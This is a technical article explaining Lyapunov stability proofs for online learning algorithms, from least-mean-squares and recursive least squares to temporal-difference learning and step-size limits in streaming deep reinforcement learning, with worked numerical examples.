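# Lyapunov Stability Analysis of Online Learning Algorithms

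## Online learning, prediction error and Lyapunov functions

An online learning algorithm fits a model to data that arrive one example at a time. It predicts the answer for each example, receives the true answer, and corrects its weights before the next example comes. Recommendation systems, credit scoring and sensor networks produce such streams. An aircraft in flight also produces one, and its autopilot has to adjust as speed and altitude change.

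Lyapunov stability analysis is a method for proving that the errors of an online learning algorithm shrink, or at least stay within a calculable bound. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which combines the errors into a single non-negative number. If every correction lowers that number, the errors cannot grow without limit, regardless of the order in which the data arrive. The method came from the theory of motion and reached learning algorithms through control engineering. It is appealing because the basic argument needs no probability model of the data.

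### One example at a time

Jin, Zheng and Guo (2026), in *Momentum LMS Theory beyond Stationarity*, set two requirements for streaming data: an algorithm should pass over each sample once, and its memory and computing costs should not grow with the length of the stream. Ordinary machine learning works differently. There one trains on a complete dataset, usually going over it many times, and then puts the finished model to use. For a model that predicts with a weighted sum, one round of the streaming loop goes like this:

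1. An input arrives, and the learner turns it into a feature vector φ, the list of numbers that the weights multiply.
2. The learner computes its prediction ŷ = θᵀφ: each weight in θ times its feature, added up.
3. The true value y arrives.
4. The learner computes the prediction error e = y − ŷ and moves the weights: θ ← θ + μφe.
5. The learner discards the example and keeps only θ.

The prediction error is always the error before the update. After the update, the learner has already used the answer, so a small error on the same example would be weak evidence that it predicts well. The step size μ sets how far the weights move in response to one error.

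The update in step 4 is the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule from Widrow and Hoff's *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960). The derivative of the squared error e² on a single example with respect to the weight θⱼ is −2eφⱼ, so moving each weight in proportion to eφⱼ lowers the squared error without averaging over data or measuring a slope. The operator of their machine, Adaline, set a pattern on a four-by-four grid of switches, read the error off a meter and adjusted 17 weights by hand, one for each switch and one for a constant. Every feature was +1 or −1, so adjusting each weight to remove a seventeenth of the error brought it to zero, which corresponds to μ = 1/17 in the notation above. Widrow and Hoff trained the machine on six patterns of the letters T, G and F, in random order and from zero weights. Their theory gave a time constant of roughly 17 patterns, meaning that the error should fall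 to about 37% of its value with every 17 patterns, and they offered the measured learning curve as confirmation.

Reducing the error on one example can make other predictions worse. For example, a learner might start with weights (0, 0) and step size μ = 0.1, while the target follows the weights (1, 1) exactly. For the features φ = (1, 2), the learner predicts 0 and the true value is 3, so the error is 3 and the update moves the weights to (0.3, 0.6). The update multiplies the error on its own example by 1 − μ‖φ‖², where ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squared features, here 5, so the error falls to 1.5. But for the features (1, −1), where the true value is 0, the prediction changes from 0 to −0.3.

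The error on a particular input can therefore rise while the learner improves, so a proof of progress needs another quantity. One candidate is the squared distance between the current weights and the best ones, which this update cut from 2 to 0.65. The core of the analysis of LMS is a proof that this distance never rises when the steps are small enough and the target is free of noise.

### What ordinary training theory guarantees

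LMS is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method in machine learning, applied to a weighted-sum model with squared loss. The theory of SGD is therefore the first place to look for a guarantee.

*Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) defines the objective F(θ) as the average loss over a fixed probability distribution of examples. At each step, the algorithm draws a fresh example independently from this distribution and moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on it. Given the past steps, this gradient equals the gradient of F on average. The classical step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite, which lets the weights travel any distance, but the sum of their squares is finite, which makes the random errors die out. If F is smooth and the noise satisfies mild conditions, the gradient of F then tends to zero with probability one.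 A point where the gradient is zero, called a stationary point, is the best setting of the weights if F is strongly convex (bowl-shaped), but in general the theory does not rule out a poor one.

A changing stream breaks several of these assumptions. If the relation between inputs and outputs drifts, there is no single F, and a stationary point of last month's objective need not be stationary for today's. The examples are also no longer independent, because successive sensor readings resemble each other. In control, the model's output affects the system that produces the next input, so the next example depends on past weights. The gradient on a new example then need not match the gradient of any fixed objective, even on average.

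The shrinking steps cause the most visible problem. The simplest possible learner has one weight and a feature that is always 1, so the weight is a running estimate of y. With step size 1/t, the estimate is the average of all the values seen. If y stays at 0 for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 1, the estimate needs another 1,000 steps to get halfway. With a constant step size of 0.2, it is past halfway after four steps, but random noise in y keeps the estimate moving forever.

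Accelerated gradient methods, which add a form of momentum to each step, can also lose their guarantees or become unstable when the features vary with time. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019) observed in *Provably Correct Learning Algorithms in the Presence of Time-Varying Features* that most analyses of these methods hold the features constant.

The two bodies of theory share a tool. The probability-one result for SGD relies on a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund about non-negative random quantities that decrease on average, apart from disturbances with a finite sum. Such a quantity is close to a Lyapunov function. The theories differ mainly in the assumptions they require about the data.

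### Four kinds of good behaviour

Stability theory describes a process by a state x and a rule that gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t)). A state that the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium, which by convention is placed at x = 0. For a learner, the state is an error, so x = 0 means perfect prediction or perfect weights. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) collect the definitions for processes that move in steps in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*.

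The equilibrium is **stable** if small errors stay small, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that an error starting within δ of zero always stays within ε of zero. It is **asymptotically stable** if it is stable and every error that starts close enough to zero also converges to zero. Convergence alone does not guarantee stability, because in some systems every error that starts near zero eventually returns there but can first move far away. The equilibrium is **exponentially stable** if the error obeys ‖x(t)‖ ≤ k‖x(0)‖e^(−λt) for some positive k and λ, which sets a minimum rate of convergence.

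An error is **uniformly ultimately bounded** if it enters a region of fixed size b after a finite time and stays there. The definition in *Nonlinear Control Lecture # 10 Time Varying and Perturbed Systems* lets that time depend on the size of the initial error, but not on when the process started. "Uniformly" refers to this independence from the start time, which matters for a learner that runs indefinitely because the guarantee has to be as good at step one million as at step one.

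Four one-line rules, each started at 1, separate the kinds.

| Rule for x(t+1) | After 1 step | After 10 | After 100 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | stable only |
| x / (1 + \|x\|) | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | asymptotically stable |
| 0.8x | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.0000000002 | exponentially stable |
| 0.8x + 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.554 | 0.500 | uniformly ultimately bounded |

After ten steps the second rule still has a smaller error than the third. It later falls behind because it slows down as the error shrinks: it halves an error of 1 in one step but needs 100 steps to halve an error of 0.01. The last rule has no equilibrium at zero, since it moves an error of zero to 0.1. Ultimate boundedness is not a weaker form of stability, because the first rule is stable but not ultimately bounded. Under that rule an error that starts at 100 stays at 100, so no single bounded region eventually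 contains the error from every start.

Engineers sometimes deliberately accept uniform ultimate boundedness instead of asymptotic stability. A control law that switches abruptly can make a machine vibrate. Smoothing the law stops the vibrations, but *Systems and Control* explains that the smoothed system may be only uniformly ultimately bounded, even though the original was asymptotically stable.

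### Lyapunov's direct method

Applying these definitions requires solving for the whole future of the process. The direct method instead uses a Lyapunov function, which is a continuous function V of the state with V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ 0, so that no step raises it. If such a function exists near the equilibrium, the equilibrium is stable. If every step from a nonzero state strictly lowers V, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

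The proof of the first claim starts with a ball of radius ε around zero. Because f is continuous and f(0) = 0, there is a smaller ball from which one step cannot leave the large one. On the shell between the two balls, V has a minimum α > 0. If a state is in the small ball and has V < α, the next state is in the large ball and still has V < α, so it cannot lie in the shell. It is therefore in the small ball, and the same argument applies to every later step.

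The Lyapunov function V gives a convergence rate when it is comparable to the squared error ‖x‖². Suppose there are positive constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ such that K₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ K₂‖x‖² and each step lowers V by at least K₃‖x‖². Then each step removes at least a fraction K₃/K₂ of V, and the equilibrium is exponentially stable. For example, if each step multiplies x by 0.8 and V = x², then K₁ = K₂ = 1 and K₃ = 0.36, so each step multiplies V by 0.64.

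An online learner's features change at every step, and the rule f changes with them, so V may also depend on time. Bof and colleagues require V to lie between two fixed positive functions of the state, W₁(x) ≤ V(t, x) ≤ W₂(x). Without the lower bound, a decreasing V does not guarantee that the error stays bounded. For example, if V = x²/(t+1) and x² grows like √(t+1), V falls at every step while the error goes to infinity.

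In continuous time, the state follows a differential equation, and the derivative dV/dt replaces the difference in V between steps. *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013) gives a version of the theorem with the same two-sided condition and the requirement that dV/dt ≤ −W₃(x) for a positive function W₃. The continuous counterpart of LMS is the gradient flow dθ/dt = γφe, where the gain γ replaces the step size.

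A continuous-time stability proof does not by itself cover the discrete algorithm that runs on a computer, because a finite step can overshoot. For dx/dt = −ax and V = x², dV/dt = −2ax² is negative for every positive a. For the discrete update x(t+1) = x − ax, the change in V is −a(2 − a)x², which is negative only while a is below 2.

Lyapunov exponents, which are distinct from Lyapunov functions, measure how fast neighbouring trajectories of a system separate or converge, and are used mostly to study chaos.

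Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the method in a thesis on the stability of motion, defended at Kharkov in 1892, and it attracted little attention for decades. It entered the study of adaptive systems through work on aircraft. The MIT rule, a popular design of the late 1950s, adjusted a controller's parameters down the gradient of the squared tracking error, where the tracking error is the difference between the actual response and a reference response. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, recount that the rule could produce instability, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the measurement of the error. Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, called the rule heuristic, pointed to simple systems in which certain inputs could make it unstable, and used Lyapunov's method to rebuild other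 researchers' designs. Lindorff and Carroll (1972), in *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, name Rang, then Shackcloth and Butchart, and Parks as the first to derive adaptive laws with guaranteed global stability this way.

The redesign reverses the usual order of work: choose V first, then pick the update that makes it fall. A first-order example from Lindorff and Carroll shows the trick. Let e be the tracking error, z the measured output and g the unknown gap between the controller's gain and the ideal one, with de/dt = −ae + gz and a > 0. Choose V = ½(Ce² + g²) for some positive constant C. Then

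dV/dt = −Cae² + g(Cez + dg/dt).

The second term could have either sign, and g is unknown, but the designer controls how the gain changes. Setting dg/dt = −Cez makes the bracket vanish and leaves −Cae², which is never positive. The update uses only e and z, both measurable, and like LMS it multiplies an error by a signal. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that the MIT rule, in hindsight, rested on only part of a Lyapunov function, because it included the performance error but not the parameter error, here g². But even the complete V stops falling as soon as e is zero, whether or not the gain is correct.

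### A bounded error, worked by hand

Return to the learner with one weight and a feature that is always 1, and give it the constant step size 0.2. Its error on the next example is its present error, less the fifth that the update removes, plus whatever the target has moved in the meantime:

e(t+1) = (1 − a)e(t) + d(t), with a = 0.2 and d(t) = y(t+1) − y(t).

Suppose the target never moves by more than 0.1 in a step, so |d| ≤ 0.1. Then |e(t+1)| ≤ 0.8|e(t)| + 0.1. Applying this over and over gives

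|e(t)| ≤ 0.8ᵗ|e(0)| + 0.5(1 − 0.8ᵗ).

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and it vanishes. The second climbs towards 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. From an initial error of 10, the error is certain to be below 0.6 after 21 steps and below 0.51 after 31. If it is ever within 0.5 it stays there, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 is 0.5 again. The bound is also the best possible. A target that rises by exactly 0.1 every step leaves the learner trailing by an amount that settles at 0.5. (From a larger start the error approaches 0.5 without quite reaching it, so strictly speaking the finite-time bound is any number above 0.5.)

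The Lyapunov function V = e² gives the same region without solving the error recursion. After one step, V is at most (0.8|e| + 0.1)², which is less than e² exactly when |e| > 0.5. V must therefore fall whenever the error is outside the region. For example, an error of 1 becomes at most 0.9, so V drops from 1 to 0.81 or less. Inside the region, V may rise. An error of 0.2 can become 0.26, which takes V from 0.04 to about 0.068. The proof still holds because an error that starts inside the region can never grow past 0.5.

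The calculation does not treat d as random, so the bound holds for every sequence of movements within the limit, including one that an opponent picks to do the most harm. The ratio of the target's movement to the step size also appears in bounds for larger models. For a momentum version of LMS with many weights, Jin and colleagues proved that the long-run error in the weights is at most of the order of ν/μ + σ, where ν measures how fast the best weights move and σ the size of the noise.

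If the target stops moving, d is zero and the rule reduces to e(t+1) = 0.8e(t), which is exponentially stable. An error of 0.5 then falls below 0.01 in 18 steps and keeps shrinking towards zero.

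## The basic proof for models linear in their parameters

With one weight and a feature that is always 1, the prediction error e equals the error in the weight, so V = e² measures both. With several weights the two errors can differ, and the standard proof defines V using the error in the weights.

The proof applies to models that are linear in their parameters, meaning that the prediction is a weighted sum of features, ŷ = θᵀφ. The features can be any fixed functions of the input, such as x, x² and sin x, so the prediction can be nonlinear in the input. The proof also assumes realizability, meaning that some fixed weights θ* predict every example exactly, so y = θ*ᵀφ. If the parameter error is θ̃ = θ* − θ, then the prediction error is e = y − ŷ = θ̃ᵀφ.

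### What one update does to V

Take V = ‖θ̃‖², the squared distance between the current weights and the best ones. The LMS update adds μφe to θ, so it subtracts the same vector from the parameter error:

θ̃⁺ = θ̃ − μφe,

where the plus sign marks a value after the update. Squaring the length of both sides gives

V⁺ = ‖θ̃‖² − 2μe(θ̃ᵀφ) + μ²e²‖φ‖².

The learner does not know θ̃, but the product θ̃ᵀφ in the middle term is just e, which it has measured. Therefore

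V⁺ − V = −2μe² + μ²e²‖φ‖² = −μe²(2 − μ‖φ‖²).

The term −2μe² comes from moving in the right direction and reduces V. The term μ²e²‖φ‖² comes from taking a step of finite length and increases V. It grows with the square of μ, so a large enough step always increases V overall. The table shows the effect of different step sizes in the earlier example, where the learner starts at (0, 0), the best weights are (1, 1), the features are (1, 2) and the error is 3. V is 2 before the update.

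| μ | μ‖φ‖² | New weights | New error on the same example | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 1 | (0.6, 1.2) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | (0.9, 1.8) | −1.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 2 | (1.2, 2.4) | −3 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | (1.5, 3.0) | −4.5 | 4.25 |

The symmetry has a geometric explanation. All the weights that fit this example, including θ*, lie on the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 3, and the update moves the weights perpendicular to that line. With μ‖φ‖² = 1, they end at the point on the line nearest the starting point. With μ‖φ‖² = 2, they end at the mirror image of the starting point across the line, which is as far from θ* as the starting point was. This holds wherever θ* lies on the line, so the update can bring the weights closer to θ* even though its position is unknown. Widrow and Hoff's operator used μ‖φ‖² = 1.

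V never rises if μ‖φ‖² < 2 on every example. If μ‖φ‖² ≤ 1, the bracket is at least 1 and each update lowers V by at least μe². Adding up the decreases over any number of steps gives a total of at most V(0), because V cannot fall below zero. Hence

e(0)² + e(1)² + e(2)² + … ≤ V(0)/μ.

An infinite series of non-negative terms can have a finite sum only if its terms tend to zero, so e tends to zero.

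The weaker condition μ‖φ‖² < 2 is not enough for that conclusion. Suppose there is one weight, with μ = 1 and φ² = 2 − 2⁻ᵗ at steps t = 1, 2, 3, .... Each update multiplies the weight error by −(1 − 2⁻ᵗ), so by −0.5, then −0.75, then −0.875. V falls at every step, but by less and less, and the weight ends up alternating between the two sides of θ* at about 29% of its original distance. If μ‖φ‖² instead never exceeds 2 − c for some fixed c > 0, the sum of squared prediction errors is at most V(0)/(cμ).

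### Normalizing the step

A fixed μ meets the limit only if the designer knows in advance how large the features can become. If ‖φ‖² can reach 400, μ must stay below 0.005. The error on an example with ‖φ‖² = 1 then shrinks by less than half a percent per update.

The learner sees φ before it updates, however, so it can scale the step to fit. The normalized update is

θ⁺ = θ + μφe/(δ + ‖φ‖²),

where δ is a small positive constant. Putting this step into the formula for V gives a change of

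−(μe²/(δ + ‖φ‖²)) · (2 − μ‖φ‖²/(δ + ‖φ‖²)).

The fraction ‖φ‖²/(δ + ‖φ‖²) is always below 1, so V cannot rise for any features if μ is between 0 and 2. Jin and colleagues use this argument for their momentum version of LMS, with μ below 1, and report that δ needs no careful tuning within a reasonable range. δ limits the weight update when all the features are close to zero. With δ = 0 and a single feature of 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the measured target would move the weight by 10μ.

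With normalization, the proof bounds the sum of e²/(δ + ‖φ‖²), which shows that e itself tends to zero if the features stay bounded, but not in general. For example, suppose that a model has a single feature that grows tenfold at every step, and that μ = 0.5. Each update removes at most half of the weight error, so the prediction error grows at least fivefold per step even though V keeps falling.

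The other drawback of normalization appears when no weights fit every example. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* that normalization can then change the solution the learner settles on, because it changes how much each example counts. For example, suppose a model with one weight alternates between two examples, φ = 1 with y = 0 and φ = 3 with y = 3. Small fixed steps lead to a weight of roughly 0.9, the least-squares answer, but small normalized steps lead to about 0.5.

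### The continuous-time version

For the gradient flow dθ/dt = γφe, Gaudio and colleagues take V = ‖θ̃‖²/(2γ). Its derivative is

dV/dt = −(1/γ)θ̃ᵀ(γφe) = −e².

The term that penalized long steps disappears, so the gain γ has no upper limit. Integrating shows that the total area under e² is at most V(0).

A finite area does not force a function to zero. Imagine a signal that is zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 1/n² at each whole time n from 2 onwards. The spikes have a total area below 1, yet the signal keeps returning to 1 forever. Barbalat's lemma excludes such cases. In words: if the total area under the absolute value of a function is finite, and the function cannot change by a given amount in an arbitrarily short time, then the function tends to zero. A bounded rate of change is enough for the second condition. For the prediction error,

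de/dt = θ̃ᵀ(dφ/dt) − γ‖φ‖²e,

and V already keeps θ̃ bounded, so e tends to zero if the features and their rates of change are bounded. The discrete proof needs no such lemma, since an error in a stream of examples cannot last for less than one whole step.

### What the bound leaves open

Let V(0) = 1 and μ = 0.1, with μ‖φ‖² ≤ 1 throughout. The squared errors then sum to at most 10. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so such errors can occur at most 1,000 times, however long the stream runs. This bound cannot be improved much. Suppose a learner has 1,000 weights, each wrong by about 0.0316, and every example activates one new feature with the value √10 ≈ 3.16. Then V(0) is 1, each example produces an error of 0.1, and each update corrects one weight completely, so the learner makes exactly 1,000 errors of 0.1.

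The bound limits how many large errors there can be, but not when they occur. The 1,000 examples could arrive in the first minute or one per year. A milder case needs only two weights, with θ̃ = (0.6, 0.8) at the start. If the features are (1, 0) for a million steps, the learner soon predicts almost perfectly. If they then become (0, 1), the next error is 0.8. So under this theorem alone, a long run of accurate predictions is no evidence that the next one will be accurate. We also can't calculate how much more error the bound allows, because V depends on the unknown θ*. Calculating a value for the bound requires a prior guess at how far the starting weights could be from the best ones.

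The weights also need not reach θ*. Suppose that θ* = (2, 0), the learner starts at (0, 0), and every feature vector is (1, 1). Each update raises both weights equally, and they converge to (1, 1), where the prediction for (1, 1) is correct. V falls from 4 to 2, not to 0. If a later example has features (1, −1), the learner predicts 0, but the true value is 2.

Gaudio and colleagues explain why V cannot be required to decrease whenever the weights are wrong: its rate of decrease would have to contain the unknown parameter error. The update responds only to e, so V stays constant whenever θ̃ is orthogonal to φ. For the weights to converge, the feature vectors must keep covering every direction, a condition called persistence of excitation.

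### Recursive least squares

LMS forgets everything except its weights. Recursive least squares (RLS) also keeps a matrix that records which directions the past features covered. After every example it holds the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors so far, plus a penalty for leaving the starting weights. The information matrix R grows by φφᵀ with each example, and its inverse P, which engineers call the covariance matrix, sets the step:

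R⁺ = R + φφᵀ, θ⁺ = θ + P⁺φe.

The Lyapunov function is V = θ̃ᵀRθ̃, which counts an error in a well-explored direction more heavily than one in an unexplored direction. The proof starts from θ̃⁺ = θ̃ − P⁺φe. Multiplying by R⁺ gives

R⁺θ̃⁺ = Rθ̃ + φ(φᵀθ̃) − φe = Rθ̃,

because φᵀθ̃ = e. The product Rθ̃ therefore never changes. A standard identity for inverses, P⁺φ = Pφ/(1 + φᵀPφ), then yields

V⁺ = θ̃⁺ᵀRθ̃ = V − e²/(1 + φᵀPφ).

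There is no step size to choose or keep below a limit. P never grows, so the denominator stays bounded when the features are bounded. The squared errors therefore have a finite sum, and e tends to zero as before.

The matrix is most useful when features resemble each other. Suppose the feature vectors alternate between (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). A normalized step with μ = 1 fits each example in turn, but after the first example each further one removes only about 0.14% of the weight error, so halving the error takes about 500 examples. If R starts with 0.001 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, RLS leaves at most 28% of the initial weight error after seeing each vector once and under 4% after seeing each ten times. However, a model with 1,000 weights needs a matrix with a million entries, which RLS updates at every step.

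*Stochastic Gradient Based Extreme Learning Machines For Online Learning* (Janakiraman, Nguyen and Assanis, 2015), which models a combustion engine, cites reports that the weights and predictions of RLS can also grow without bound when a model has many redundant features. These reports do not contradict the proof above, which limits ‖θ̃‖² to V(0) divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the starting R. That eigenvalue measures how much information R holds about the direction it covers least. If it is nearly zero, the limit is too large to be useful. The proof also assumes an exact fit, which real data do not satisfy. The paper replaces RLS with a gradient update that has its own Lyapunov proof.

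Plain RLS gives old examples the same weight as new ones. With a single constant feature it computes a running average, which is slow to follow a jump in the target. The usual remedy is exponential forgetting: multiply R by a factor λ slightly below 1 before adding the new example. Repeating the calculation with R⁺ = λR + φφᵀ gives

V⁺ = λ(V − e²/(λ + φᵀPφ)).

V now shrinks by at least the factor λ at every step, even when the error is zero, but the weight error need not shrink, because V measures it with a matrix R that is itself shrinking. In a direction that no new feature vector covers, R decays like λᵗ, and V decays with it while the weight error stays the same. V therefore no longer has the fixed lower bound that the direct method requires of a time-dependent Lyapunov function.

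Forgetting can make the inverse matrix P grow so large that a small error in a target causes a large change in the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, R starts as the identity matrix, λ = 0.99, and the features are (1, 0) for 1,000 steps. The entry of P for the unused second weight grows from 1 to about 23,000. If the next example has features (0, 0.1) and a target that is off by 0.05, this error alone moves the second weight by 0.5, compared with 0.005 without forgetting. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) calls this growth of P covariance windup and shows that persistently exciting features keep the smallest eigenvalue of R above a positive constant. According to *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020), stability is difficult to guarantee when the features are not persistently exciting.

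Forgetting therefore adds a condition on the data to a proof that needed none. Researchers have tried to weaken this condition by changing what the algorithm forgets, for example by discounting old information only in some directions. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) gives theorems for when the parameter error is stable, stable uniformly over starting times, and convergent at a geometric rate. Each stronger result requires another condition on V. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) likewise gives separate conditions for stability and uniform stability. Its results cover many forgetting rules and still assume that fixed weights fit every example.

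### Four premises

The LMS proof rests on four assumptions, and each enters at a particular line.

1. Realizability gives e = θ̃ᵀφ. If the target contains a disturbance v, then e = θ̃ᵀφ + v, the middle term of V⁺ becomes −2μe(e − v), and its sign is no longer certain.
2. A bounded step keeps 2 − μ‖φ‖² positive.
3. A fixed target means that θ* stays in place. Under drift each movement of θ* is added to θ̃, and V can rise between updates.
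4. The target does not depend on the learner. The true value is θ*ᵀφ whatever the learner predicts.

The proof does not assume that the examples are independent, drawn from a probability distribution, or presented in a particular order. The features may even depend on the learner's past predictions, as they do in control, as long as the relation between the features and the target holds regardless of what the learner does.

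### When the target contains the learner's own prediction

Temporal-difference (TD) learning violates the fourth premise by design. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment and receives rewards. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. (This γ is unrelated to the gain of the gradient flow.) Waiting for the rewards would be slow, so TD learning uses a later prediction in place of the outcome. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, give the example of someone who predicts every day where a stock index will end the year. If the prediction drops sharply one day, the earlier predictions were probably too high, and the person can correct them before the year ends.

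With linear features the update has the familiar form θ⁺ = θ + μφe, but the error is now

e = r + γθᵀφ′ − θᵀφ,

where r is the reward and φ′ holds the features of the next state. The term γθᵀφ′ is the learner's own prediction, and it moves whenever the weights move.

A tiny example, which Sutton and colleagues take from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, shows what can happen. A model has one weight w and a single feature, which is 1 in one state and 2 in another, so it assigns them the values w and 2w. The process moves from the state valued w to the state valued 2w, and the reward is 0. The prediction is w and the target is 2γw, so e = (2γ − 1)w and

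w⁺ = (1 + μ(2γ − 1))w.

If γ is above 1/2, the factor exceeds 1 for every positive step size. When all rewards are zero, the correct weight is 0, but repeating this update drives w away from it, more slowly when μ is smaller. With γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so a weight of 10 exceeds 20,000 after 100 updates.

The other three premises hold here, since a weight of 0 fits both states exactly, that ideal weight never changes, and μφ² is 0.1. But the proof also requires the error e to equal θ̃ᵀφ, which is −w here, and the actual error is (2γ − 1)w. When γ is above 1/2, the two have opposite signs, so every update moves w away from zero. If γ is below 1/2, the error has the right sign and is only too small, so w still converges to zero.

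A learner that follows the policy it is evaluating (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) cannot see only that one transition, because it has to leave the state valued 2w again, and the updates it makes there pull the weight down. Off-policy learning removes this protection, since it evaluates one policy with data that another policy generated. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, moving left from either state leads to the state valued w, and moving right leads to the state valued 2w. The policy under evaluation always goes right, while the policy that generates the data goes each way half the time. To correct for this difference, the learner doubles the updates after right moves and skips those after left moves. With γ = 0.9, μ = 0.1 and w = 10, a right move from the state valued w adds 1.6 to the weight, and a right move from the state valued 2w subtracts 0.8. The two happen equally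 often, so w diverges. By the same arithmetic, w diverges for any discount γ above 5/6.

Suppose instead that the data come from the policy that always goes right. The process then passes through the state valued w at most once and stays in the other state. With the same numbers, w rises once, from 10 to 10.8, and each later update shrinks it by 4%. Whether w diverges depends on how often the learner updates each state. At γ = 0.9, it diverges only if more than a third of the updates come from the state valued w.

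### Restoring the proof

When the features are linear and the data come from the policy being evaluated, a Lyapunov argument works again, though only for the average update. Let θ* now stand for the weights at which the average update is zero, let V = ‖θ̃‖² as before, and write u = θ̃ᵀφ and u′ = θ̃ᵀφ′ for the errors in the values of the current and next states relative to θ*. The average update subtracts μE[φ(u − γu′)] from θ̃, where E denotes the average over the states that the process visits in the long run. V therefore changes by

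−2μE[u(u − γu′)] + μ²‖E[φ(u − γu′)]‖².

In the long run the next state is distributed exactly like the current one, so E[u′²] = E[u²]. The product uu′ is never more than (u² + u′²)/2, so E[uu′] is at most E[u²], and the first term is at most −2μ(1 − γ)E[u²]. If ‖φ‖ ≤ 1, the second term is at most μ²(1 + γ)²E[u²]. Together, V changes by at most

−μE[u²](2(1 − γ) − μ(1 + γ)²).

With γ = 0, this is the LMS result for features of length 1. The safe range of step sizes shrinks as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.9 the bound guarantees a decrease only for μ below about 0.055. With off-policy data, the equality E[u′²] = E[u²] no longer holds. In the example of left and right moves, u² averages 2.5w² over the states where updates begin and 4w² over the states the evaluated policy leads to.

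The full theorem has to handle individual noisy updates, any of which can raise V. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that linear TD learning converges with probability one when the learner updates states in the order the process visits them. They described the limit as the solution of a set of linear equations and bounded its approximation error. The limit is generally not the most accurate setting of the weights, because the algorithm does not descend any fixed error function. They also showed that the algorithm can diverge when the states to update are chosen in some other way.

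They also constructed a nonlinear model for which TD learning diverges even on data from the policy being evaluated, so both conditions matter. They called the model somewhat contrived and presented it as a warning about nonlinear models rather than a reason to avoid them. They left open whether neural networks could fail in the same way.

For linear features and off-policy data, Sutton and colleagues restored stability with emphatic TD. This method weights each update using an estimate of how much time the evaluated policy would spend in each state if it took over from the data-generating policy. In the example of left and right moves, this changes the two states' weights from 0.5 each to 0.5 and 9.5. The state valued w then has 5% of the total weight, well below the one-third limit for stability, so the average update is stable. Sutton and colleagues prove that the average update is stable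 in general, a property they treat as a prerequisite for convergence.

### Step limits in streaming deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks as value functions, so the theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy does not cover it. Most such systems also store past experience and average over batches of it. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) showed that these methods perform badly when they learn from each experience once and then discard it. On simulated robots, a classic streaming algorithm diverged even with a step size of 10⁻¹¹. Their remedy includes a limit on the step size that closely resembles the one for LMS.

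Their starting point is the effective step size, the fraction of the error on an example that an update removes:

ξ = (e − e⁺)/e.

For LMS it equals μ‖φ‖² exactly, and a value above 1 means that the update has overshot its target. For a network one could try a step, measure ξ and shorten the step until ξ is small enough, but every trial requires another pass through the network. Elsayed and colleagues therefore use an upper estimate. Their rule, overshooting-bounded gradient descent (ObGD), keeps the step size at or below

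1/(κ · max(|e|, 1) · ‖z‖₁).

Here z takes the place of φ and is a sum of past gradients of the network's output, with older gradients given less weight. The norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of z's entries, and κ is a safety factor, typically 2 for a value function.

This is a heuristic because it assumes that the network is nearly linear in its weights over one step, and that no entry of the difference between the discounted gradient at the next state and the gradient at the current one exceeds 1 in absolute value. The second assumption is plausible for neighbouring states, but nothing enforces it. Even where both hold, limiting overshoot does not prove Lyapunov stability, because the target still contains the learner's own prediction. In the example with values w and 2w, each update enlarges the error without changing its sign, so no update overshoots. With γ = 0.9, κ = 2 and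 no memory of past gradients, ObGD would still move w by 0.5 at every update. Starting from 10, the weight would reach 60 after 100 updates and keep growing linearly, whereas without the limit it would grow exponentially.

In practice, the streaming actor-critic algorithm stayed stable over 20 million steps on simulated control tasks with one set of hyperparameters, while PPO, a standard batch method, lost performance on every task in that comparison. However, the step limit was one of several changes, which also included normalized activations, scaled observations and rewards, and a sparse initialization.

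*Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) explains that the rule is useful because successive updates in a stream are strongly correlated, and its limit keeps the network's behaviour after an update close to its behaviour before. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) compares ObGD with the widely used Adam optimizer for robotics.

Sharifnassab and colleagues returned to normalized LMS. They choose the step so that an update should remove a fixed fraction η of the current error. In the simplest case, this gives a step size of η/‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the predicted value. The rule treats the target as fixed during the update and sets the size of the step, whereas ObGD only caps it. The calculation again assumes local linearity, which they tested on three simulated robot tasks with the memory of past gradients switched off. In all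 but the most extreme 2% of updates, the actual change in the predicted value was between about 0.88 and 1.07 times the intended change.

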